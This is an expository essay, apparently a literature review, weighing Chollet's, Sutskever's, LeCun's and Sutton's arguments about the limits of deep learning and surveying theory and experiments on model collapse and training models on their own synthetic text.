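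*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks were from that experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, one after 100 games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. A developer with enough data can therefore greatly increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

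In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet turns this into an argument against deep learning itself. He describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to data, with parameters that no longer change. It can retrieve and blend the small programs it picked up in training, but it cannot write a new program when it meets something really new. For example, when asked whether 10 kilos of steel weigh more than one kilo of feathers, early versions of ChatGPT said they weigh the same, because the web is full of the version with one kilo of each. He also says that models had grown by four or five orders of magnitude since 2017 without any progress on these problems, and that scaling laws look impressive because the benchmarks are "effectively memorization tests".

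The 2026 results are a serious problem for this argument, because Chollet built the ARC-AGI series to defeat memorisation. ARC Prize also observed that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules and the order of planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote new software for each game. For one maze game it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and model moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on screen. This is very close to what the textbook said deep learning models could not do on their own.

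A weaker version of Chollet's argument could still be right about networks that answer in one pass. A network that reasons for thousands of steps and reads back its own notes is different because it is doing a kind of search. The weaker argument would count against pretraining alone, but the deep-learning paradigm already includes RL and long reasoning.

The better defence is that the test counts only experience within the game, while Chollet's definition also counts experience from before it. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, Astra did not learn each new game from as little experience as the human players did. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set, for instance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that tests based on Chollet's approach may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general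 intelligence.

In March, The Decoder reported Chollet's view that a truly general system would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3 unaided, because ordinary people can. He did not claim that a system which solves it must be general. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's release he said progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen, and he brought his AGI forecast forward.

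Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reads the same result as a vindication. He points out that he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, and that Astra builds them. He says the key question is how robust this ability is. Astra does suggest that symbols are useful, but as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, no engineer wrote the notation by hand. If a neural network developed the notation in training, that weakens the case for building symbolic parts separately.

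### Sutskever and the learner driver

In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever says there is "nothing deep learning can't do". But he complains that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over badly to others.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first, only more so. Developers collect every programming problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them. They may also design RL environments with the published tests in mind. This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and later bring back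 the first.

Sutskever accepts that evolution explains people's advantage in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people didn't evolve to write code, yet they learn it quickly and reliably, so he concludes that they may have a better learning algorithm. He suspects that part of it is a robust value function, an internal sense of how well things are going. A learner driver notices a bad turn at once, while a model in ordinary RL may not get a score until the end of a long task.

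Driving is the standard example of sample efficiency, the amount of skill a learner gets from a given amount of experience. Sutskever says a teenager is ready to drive after 10 hours. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. The robotaxi company Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far.

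That ratio overstates the machine's disadvantage. Waymo's miles include its commercial service, which the company could offer only once the system drove well, and the public expects a robotaxi to be much safer than a newly licensed teenager. The teenager also had about 80,000 waking hours of seeing and moving before those 50 hours of practice. A fairer comparison would start with a system that already had broad training and measure how much experience it needed to learn one new thing. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra does better than the median player by this measure. For physical skills, people still seem to do much better.

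Children also learn language from far fewer words than large models do. Frank (2023), a developmental psychologist, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's comparison, which counts the bytes that reach a child's eyes. If those bytes count as training data, the child has had about as much as a large model and is not especially efficient. If only words count, the child is thousands of times more efficient, and the visual bytes explain none of the difference. The truth is probably in between, but using both arguments at full strength counts the same advantage twice.

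Sutskever also thinks that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that the field is now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. Text is finite, and he doubts that 100 times more scale would transform everything. His doubt fits the scaling laws, under which 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only about a fifth. He notes that testing new ideas can take little compute. The first Transformer experiments, for example, used no more than 64 chips.

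The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about 16-fold in the year after the interview, which is evidence against the idea that test scores have little to do with real work. Yet Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 than on that index, which is the kind of gap Sutskever described. Sutskever's company and LeCun's both raised their money on the promise of a different approach, so neither is a neutral judge, and neither are the companies that sell scaled-up models.

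### Learning after training ends

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before release. The model can use information in its context, including its own notes, but a month of work for a customer doesn't change its parameters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that the ability to learn is "almost a defining feature" of AGI, and that his company is working very hard on continual learning.

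Continuing to train the model as it works could fix this, but training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It would also be less practical to run. A company can now serve millions of customers with one set of parameters, but if every customer's copy learned different things, it would have to store and run millions of sets. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, therefore thinks memory in something like a file system is more practical than memory in the parameters, according to Effron's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. He also says that training on narrow domains like mathematics and code generalises surprisingly well, which is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's example of the first student.

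Files can help a model a lot without any change to its parameters. The provider adapter's effect on Astra's score shows how much a model can gain from keeping its earlier reasoning. But files work best for knowledge that someone can write down, such as a customer's preferred format. An experienced editor's sense of which paragraph to cut is much harder to write down. Whether files are enough for near-human AI depends on how much skilled work relies on that kind of knowledge, which nobody has measured.

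On the Sequoia Capital podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his co-founder Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its understanding of the world from its own experience. They therefore call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

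The argument is persuasive for shops and hospitals, where a simulation leaves out most of what can go wrong. It is much weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker covers everything that makes a proof correct. Vinyals similarly says that language models are short of data in a way that game-playing systems never were, since a game's rules can generate endless new positions.

### Language models, Transformers and deep learning

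LeCun's, Sutskever's and Chollet's arguments support different conclusions, though people often quote them together as evidence that "deep learning has hit a wall". Most of the remedies they propose are themselves deep learning.

| Who | What they think is missing | Their remedy | Is the remedy deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Understanding of the physical world | World models that predict abstract representations | Yes |
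| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as people's | A learning principle he has not disclosed | By his account, yes |
| Sutton | Learning from experience after training | Networks that keep learning without forgetting | Yes |
| Chollet | Writing new programs for new situations | Program search, with neural networks as a guide | Partly |

**Language models alone will fall short.** This is the most plausible of the conclusions, and LeCun's data argument supports it. But the criticism is nearly out of date, because developers already add images, reinforcement learning, tools and memory to models that began by predicting text.

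None of these arguments establishes that Transformers will fall short. V-JEPA 2 is built from Transformers, so LeCun's case is mostly about what a network should predict and what data it should learn from. A better architecture may well exist, but that would not show that Transformers cannot reach near-human AI.

Only Chollet's textbook argues that deep learning will fall short of near-human AI, and the 2026 results have weakened its argument the most. A world model of the kind LeCun proposes and the trillion-parameter network Sutton wants to build are both large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so they would still be deep learning.

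The distinction matters because the claim about human parity concerns *today's* methods. If LeCun or Sutton is right, deep learning could still reach near-human AI, but only after someone adds an ingredient that current models lack. The delay would depend on how hard that ingredient is to find. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed whether the large companies might be content to scale for now and would move their researchers to looking for new ideas if scaling stalled. The search would then have far more people and computing power than it has today, though that wouldn't guarantee a quick discovery.

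## Mathematical results on training models on their own output

Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of human text only if models can train on it without getting worse. The best-known result is discouraging. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which a model's output ends up in the next model's training data and, over several generations, the models represent the original data less accurately. They first lose the tails of the distribution, meaning rare things such as unusual words. Later they produce a narrow range of outputs that may look little like the original data.

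Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error that build up over the generations. The main one is statistical and arises because a finite sample always misses something. The other two occur when the model is too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and when training fails to find the best fit the model can produce.

Statistical error alone can make models lose variety when each trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose a model has learned the exact frequency of every word in a collection and then writes 1,000 words. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Words keep dropping out until only one is left.

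They also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of each passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. The model reached a perplexity of 34 on real text, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Later generations did worse, and some of their output was text the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models degraded only slightly.

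This result is fairly mild, since the models got worse but did not become useless. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual text before training. In *Position*, a critical review of the collapse literature, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report that perplexity in the preprint rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

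### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A simple example starts with a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and each generation fits a new normal distribution to *n* samples from the previous one. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the distribution that produced the samples. After *k* generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*.

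| Generations | Variance left, *n* = 100 | Variance left, *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues used this corrected version and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) explain in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. Equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel, since a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75%. With *n* = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. The average stays at 1 only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. Without the correction, a typical run keeps about 13%.

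Shumailov and colleagues also proved that the expected distance between the fitted distribution and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean wanders at random, not because variety is lost. If the variance estimate divides by *n* − 1, where *n* is the sample size, the mean's average squared drift after *k* generations is *k*/*n* times the original variance. If it divides by *n*, the average squared drift never exceeds the original variance. The two estimates are almost the same for large samples, so it is hard to conclude much from the word "diverges" here.

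The speed of collapse matters more in practice. Suresh and colleagues show that the number of generations before the variance vanishes is roughly proportional to *n*. Schaeffer and colleagues do a similar calculation for words and conclude that, with a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

Rare items disappear much sooner, because a word's survival depends on how often it occurs and not on the size of the whole dataset. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs 100 times in the original data has about an 86% chance of surviving 100 generations of pure self-training. A word that occurs once has about a 2% chance of surviving 100 generations and about a 16% chance of surviving ten. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that developers can prevent collapse by enlarging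 the dataset each generation, and that they must enlarge it faster if the fitting method is biased.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

All these results assume that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that it is more realistic to assume that data accumulate. They pretrained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the loss on unseen stories rose over the generations. When they added the output to everything collected so far, the loss stayed the same or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

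Linear regression explains the difference. A model learns to predict a number from *d* inputs, using *T* examples with noise of variance σ². It then labels the examples for the next round, with fresh noise. Call the first model's test error *E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1). *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) had shown that if each round's data replace the last, the error after *n* rounds is *nE*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if the data accumulate, the error is

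*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*. Round *i* contributes only a fraction 1/*i* of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much. Test error squares this effect, and the sum of 1/*i*² is finite.

With σ² = 1, *d* = 10 and *T* = 111, the first error is 0.1. The last column shows what the error would be if people had labelled all the accumulated examples.

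| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Same amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.155 | about 0.01 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.163 | about 0.001 |

Dataset size explains only part of the gap. If developers discard the real data but enlarge each new synthetic dataset to match the accumulated total, the error still grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of *n*.

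These formulas describe averages, which can mislead, as the bell curve shows. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, for regression, individual runs behave the same way as the average. With probability one, the error diverges when each model's output replaces the earlier training data, and does not diverge when the output is added to that data.

Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood models avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which models trained on accumulated data collapse arbitrarily fast. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with an image model, the faces generated after training on accumulated data kept the main variations, such as gender, but lost details such as glasses.

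Developers also can't train on an ever-growing dataset forever. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) write that the most realistic assumption is that developers keep all their data and train on a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues say the loss appears to stabilise in this case, although nobody had proved it when they wrote.

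### Whether 1% is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They state that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They also study regression, and when the number of examples *n* is large compared with the number of inputs *d*, the test error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *c*² measures how far the synthetic labels are from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. The error therefore levels off unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

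Whether this matters depends on the numbers. Take σ² = 1 and *c*² = 1, which is very poor synthetic data.

| Synthetic share | Error that never goes away | Examples per input before it equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

At 1% synthetic data, the harm is so small that a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice it, and better synthetic data reduces it further. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and generated stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the gains from more data. The researchers predicted that a plateau or a much worse scaling exponent would follow.

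Dohmatob's and Gerstgrasser's results are largely compatible because they define collapse differently. In the accumulation example above, after 100 rounds there is 100 times as much data, and the error has risen from 0.1 to 0.163. These models have not collapsed by the definition Gerstgrasser and colleagues use in their theory, which is error that grows without limit. They have collapsed according to Dohmatob and colleagues, who use the term when more data stops helping. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and here it is about 160 times larger.

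Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Two groups even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One called it collapse and the other called it evidence against collapse. Schaeffer co-wrote the accumulation paper, so he has taken a side in this dispute, but the definitions differ whichever side is right.

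Unchecked synthetic text that accumulates alongside human text may do little harm, but in the regression example it is no substitute for the human text that is in short supply. The example is even less encouraging for recursive self-improvement, since no later model is better than the first. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that developers need more human data to prevent collapse than earlier work implied.

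### "Escaping Collapse"

None of these loops includes any checking. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies how much outside help a loop needs to keep improving. It starts with a fixed list of prompts and assumes that every answer is either good or bad. Each round then works as follows.

1. The current model answers every prompt *k* times.
2. A checker keeps a good answer for each prompt that has one.
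3. The prompts without a good answer go to an outside source, such as a human expert, who gets at least a fraction β of them right. Nobody needs to know which ones.
4. Both sets of answers join the training data from earlier rounds. The outside answers always get the same total weight, α.
5. The next model trains on everything.

Amin and colleagues prove that the share of bad answers falls below any target ε, with high probability, after about ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1 rounds. A less accurate expert makes the loop take longer to reach the same target. With 7,000 prompts, α = 0.05 and a target of 95% good answers (ε = 0.05), an expert that gets 10% of the failed prompts right (β = 0.1) needs 58 rounds and about 170 attempts per prompt. An expert that gets 1% right needs about 570 rounds and 2,150 attempts per prompt.

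The proof depends on the fixed weight. As the list of failed prompts gets shorter, each one gets a larger share of α, so a correct answer that arrives late outweighs all the wrong answers that came before it. The next model then gives the correct answer at least some of the time. With enough attempts, it almost certainly produces that answer at least once, the checker keeps it, and the prompt is solved. Both α and β have to be above zero, because otherwise a model that starts out wrong on every prompt would never produce a correct answer for the checker to keep.

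The assumptions are strong. The learner must fit its training data perfectly, and the checker must never make a mistake, a reasonable requirement for arithmetic but not for essays. The expert must also correctly answer a fraction β of whatever questions remain, however hard they are. Amin and colleagues admit that people might answer the easiest tenth and then hardly any of the rest, but they argue that people can do more when they have an improved model's nearly correct answers to work from. This may be true, but it comes close to assuming that someone outside the loop can always solve some of what the model can't.

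The guarantee also covers only the prompts on the list. If each round fixes a tenth of the remaining failures, each gain is 0.9 times the previous one, so improvement slows as the score approaches perfect. The theorem therefore supports steady improvement towards a goal people have set, but gives no reason to expect acceleration.

Amin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

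| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% |
| Five rounds on all of its own answers | 15.3% |
| Five rounds on its own correct answers only | 37.1% |
| The same, plus weak outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |

The "outside" source in this experiment was another copy of the pretrained Gemma, given extra attempts at the problems the model had failed. The best result used no human solutions, only an outside answer key, and the checked loop did better than training on worked solutions by people. On a set of Python problems, the outside answers made no clear difference to test scores.

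### What a closed loop can't learn

The condition that α and β exceed zero is one case of a general argument. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality, a theorem, implies that processing a source can't increase its mutual information with a third thing. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies this to a self-training loop. The model's output depends only on the model and random noise, so it can't carry more information about the learning target than the model already had, and neither can the next model that trains on it.

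A model whose training data end in June, for instance, cannot learn who won a November election by training on its own articles about it, even if it writes a million. The inequality applies to learners of any size.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists several ways to bring outside information into a loop where a model trains on its own output: fresh human data, feedback from an environment, and a fixed verifier that does not depend on the current model. A judge that changes along with the model doesn't count. The paper describes a loop whose judge wrote plausible critiques in every round while quality fell steadily.

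Training on another model's output can also add new information. Vu and colleagues analysed the case where several organisations each train a model on their own private data and on one another's published output. Knowledge from the private data spreads between the models, though the models also become more alike. Distillation works for a similar reason, because the student learns what the teacher had already learned. But the group of models as a whole still can't learn anything that was in nobody's data.

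This argument is limited because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. A 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes completely determines those primes, but in practice nobody can find them with an ordinary computer. Similarly, the standard axioms of mathematics were in print for decades before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out a loop that searches, checks and trains on what it finds, turning implicit information into skill that a model can use.

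*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical about self-improvement in current models, accepts this point. It holds that conservation of information sets a limit, and that different search procedures can reach different parts of what that limit allows. It adds that a self-improvement loop needs some criterion other than matching the model's current output.

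So the argument is strongest for facts that someone has to observe, such as how patients respond to a drug, and weakest for mathematics and code. Machine-learning research seems to fall in between. Training a small network to test a new method is a computation, so a system could do it without any new human data. But it would have to find out from customers whether the method helps with their work.

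### From simple learners to large models

The information argument applies to large models because it holds for any learner. But it also assumes a closed training loop, an assumption that often fails in practice. Developers keep old data, buy new data and filter both, and people choose which model outputs to post online. Each of these choices can bring in outside information.

The numbers don't carry over in the same way. The factor 1 − 1/*n* applies to a bell curve with two parameters, and the bound of π²/6 applies to linear regression. Vu and colleagues cite work that extends the bound to a wider class of models whose fitting errors follow a bell curve when there is enough data, but it isn't clear that a network with billions of parameters behaves like that. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even in simplified networks, poor synthetic data harmed larger models more in some conditions and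 less in others.

Synthetic text is attractive partly because a language model can rewrite a badly written page more clearly without losing its content, whereas the simple learners in the regression examples can only copy their own fit and add noise. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale pretraining on synthetic text did not necessarily make models worse. Most of the benefit came from rephrased web text mixed with natural text, while newly written textbook-style material often did harm. This result contradicts the claim that synthetic data always hurts, but it doesn't show what happens after repeated rounds.

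The prediction that models will lose rare material deserves the most attention. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the catastrophic versions of collapse but still expect models to lose some of the rare material in real data, though they don't know how much or how fast. A model's average loss could hide this, because rare material contributes little to it. The theorems give no rate for a large Transformer trained on a mixture of human and generated text, so direct tests, such as the recursive pretraining of the open language model OLMo-2, are more useful here than further results about bell curves.

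## Experiments that train models on their own unchecked text

OLMo-2 is a family of open language models whose developers also published the pretraining data, so researchers can train a model on its own output and then measure how well it still predicts the text it first learned from. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a billion tokens, and the researchers continued pretraining it on them without checking them. The model started each text from nothing, or from 3 or 64 tokens of the original corpus.

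The scores below are averages over six standard tests, in the order start, round 1, round 2, round 3.

| Each text started from | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9, 59.5, 58.9, 58.6 | 65.3, 64.5, 64.2, 63.6 |
| 3 tokens of real text | 59.9, 59.2, 58.7, 58.4 | 65.3, 64.6, 64.0, 63.1 |
| 64 tokens of real text | 59.9, 59.8, 59.5, 59.0 | 65.3, 64.0, 63.9, 63.6 |

All 18 retrained models scored below the model they came from. The losses are small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points after three rounds, so this is slow decay and nothing like the nonsense that the phrase "model collapse" suggests. Perplexity on the original corpus rose as well, from 11.0 to 11.8 for the 7B model writing from nothing. (The 13B model's perplexity improved after its first round of writing from nothing, then got worse.)

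When the 7B model wrote without a prompt, its score fell most on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 29.0 to 26.0. Its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU barely changed. This fits the prediction that models lose rare material first, but the 13B model's score fell most on a reading-comprehension test, so the pattern isn't consistent.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested three versions of a filter. The 7B model generated three times as much text as needed, and they kept the third that was most, moderately or least predictable to the model. After one round, the averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 at the start, so at best the filter offset the drop. The filter measures only how familiar a text is to the model that wrote it, so familiar mistakes easily get through.

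To rule out a fault in the training recipe, they ran it on a billion tokens of real text from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of training. The 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3, so the harm came from the synthetic text. Another control, on the original pretraining corpus, gives the 7B model a surprisingly high 66.3, but its perplexity matches the other control's to three decimal places, so the entry may be an error. When GPT-4o compared pairs of samples, it chose the original corpus over the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of pairs after one round and 98% after three.

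The loop never produced a first gain, so there is no ratio of successive gains, r, to calculate.

### Text from an empty prompt

Training models on their own unprompted text doesn't always hurt them. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models write 5 million tokens without a prompt, 1/200 of the amount in the OLMo-2 experiment. They then trained the models on this text for 40 passes at a very low learning rate, so the parameters changed only a little.

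Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code after training on its own unchecked text. The same amount of human text did not produce those gains, but it came from a multilingual public collection, which makes it a weak comparison for English arithmetic problems. Some of the gains were temporary. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on text sampled at a high temperature, meaning with more randomness, produced an early gain that faded as training continued.

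LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, didn't benefit in the same way. It improved a little on comprehension tests, where training on human text often worked as well or better. It didn't improve at mathematics, and it got substantially worse at coding.

They then trained the small Qwen model on text from four models, including itself. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B but has a different training recipe, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. When they trained the LLaMA model instead, Qwen's text helped no more than LLaMA's own.

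Neither similarity to the test problems nor the text's average loss explains the gain. Training on the samples least similar to GSM8K problems gave the same gain as training on the more similar ones. At the highest temperature, the student's loss was 9.10 per token on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, but only its own text helped. Small models reach a loss of 3 to 4 on ordinary web text, so by the usual standards both collections were close to noise.

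Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining but doesn't fully use. If they are right, the gains are limited, because the abilities have to be there already. They didn't measure how the training updates from different writers compare, so shared lineage is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation. They also tested only a few small models.

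The same training also made models forget text they had memorised. Before training on its own output, Pythia-6.9B, an open model with documented pretraining data, could complete about 540 of 30,000 test passages from the web, Wikipedia and emails word for word. Afterwards it could complete about 34, while its scores on two common-sense and science tests rose by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This forgetting is good for privacy, but it also closely resembles the loss of rare material that the theory of model collapse predicts, even though test scores improved.

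### Rewriting documents by people

A model that rewrites a real document works from an outside source. In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rephrase documents and trained the same model on the rephrasings, without a stronger teacher.

Their best results came on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts. Training on the texts themselves, for up to 840 million tokens, improved performance by at most 3.5%, while training on the same number of tokens of rephrased text improved it by 16.6%. The model presumably learns a fact better when the training text words it in many different ways. The gain kept growing even after hundreds of rephrasings of each document, but each doubling of the number of rephrasings added the same amount, so each extra rephrasing helped less than the one before.

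The method helped much less with anatomy. Kotha and colleagues trained the model on *Gray's Anatomy* and tested it on the anatomy questions in MMLU. Training on the original textbook added at most 1.5%, and training on the rephrased version added 3.0%. Giving the model relevant passages from the book with each question added 12.6%, so the book contained useful information that the model didn't learn from training. The researchers suspect the method helped more on QuALITY because people wrote its questions about the exact texts used for training, while the anatomy questions probably didn't come from *Gray's Anatomy*.

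Rephrasing treats each document separately. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to use the connections between documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Their method had four steps.

1. Pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters on a fixed collection of real text.
2. Find pairs of similar documents in the collection.
3. Train the model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
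4. Use it to write a large new collection, then train a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

No outside model wrote any of the text. The experiment compared the resulting model with one trained 20 times on the real text and one that had far more real text to train on. All three trained on the same number of tokens.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
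| Real text available | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| Synthetic text | 75 billion | 125 billion |
| Average accuracy when rereading real text | 47.66 | 55.35 |
| Gain from adding synthetic text | 2.32 | 0.84 |
| Gain from far more real text | 5.54 | 1.73 |

Synthetic text therefore gave 42% of the benefit of extra real text in the smaller run and 48% in the larger one. This is the best evidence here that a model can get more out of a fixed body of human text by writing about it. The result is consistent with the information argument, because the connections were already in the collection and ordinary pretraining had not extracted them. But the method takes more compute than the table shows, since the matched budget leaves out training the writer and generating the text. The larger run's gain is under one point, and on some tests synthetic text beat the extra real text, which suggests that those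 tests were no longer measuring much.

An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smaller run and 8.7% in the larger, compared with 1.8% of real documents. A model trained on the synthetic documents can still learn how their subjects relate, but it may also learn the mistakes.

Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), presents this method as one of three ways to make AI less dependent on people. The others are learning from small specialised collections and letting AI search for training algorithms. Yang calls the work as a whole "a small step".

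Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, asked how much more a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were no constraint. Their 300-million-parameter student had a loss of 3.55 on unseen web text when it trained on the real text alone. Mixing in 32 rephrasings of each document lowered the loss to 3.41. Without the rephrasings, the student would have needed 1.48 times as much real text to reach that loss.

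They improved on this with "megadocs", long documents made from many pieces of synthetic text. In stitched rephrasing, they join all the rephrasings of a document end to end and put the original last, which raised the 1.48 to 1.64. In the other version, the writer splits a real document into pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning before each new piece, explaining how it follows from what came before. That raised it to 1.80. Average accuracy on three science and common-sense tests rose by 5% with plain rephrasing, 6% with stitching and 9% with inserted reasoning.

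Each synthetic token was worth much less than a real one. The 32 rephrasings of 164,000 documents, at an average of 708 tokens each, come to about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, and they had the same effect as 96 million extra real ones. That is roughly 39 synthetic tokens for each real token. A developer who has run out of text but has spare chips might still accept that ratio.

However, megadocs are not self-training, because a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote them. It is far larger than the student and had learned from far more text, so some of the gain could come from its knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain all of the gain, because a student five times larger gained even more from the same writer. They are more concerned about this explanation for the version with inserted reasoning, which also had the largest gain.

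They also tested real self-distillation, in which a model trains on unprompted text from an earlier model with the same design and the same data. This helped a single model. Averaging the predictions of many independently trained models also helps, but they estimate that the loss of such a group levels off at about the same level whether the models are ordinary (3.31) or self-distilled (3.32). Self-distillation seems to give one model the benefit of averaging two, a gain that is available only once.

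### What a better writer adds

Rephrasing becomes recursive only if the improved model writes better training text than the original did. Kotha and colleagues tested this step by training the same student, an 8B Llama model, on rephrasings written by models of different sizes. Replacing a 3B writer with an 8B one improved the student's performance by 3.8%, while replacing the 8B writer with a 70B one improved it by only 1.2%.

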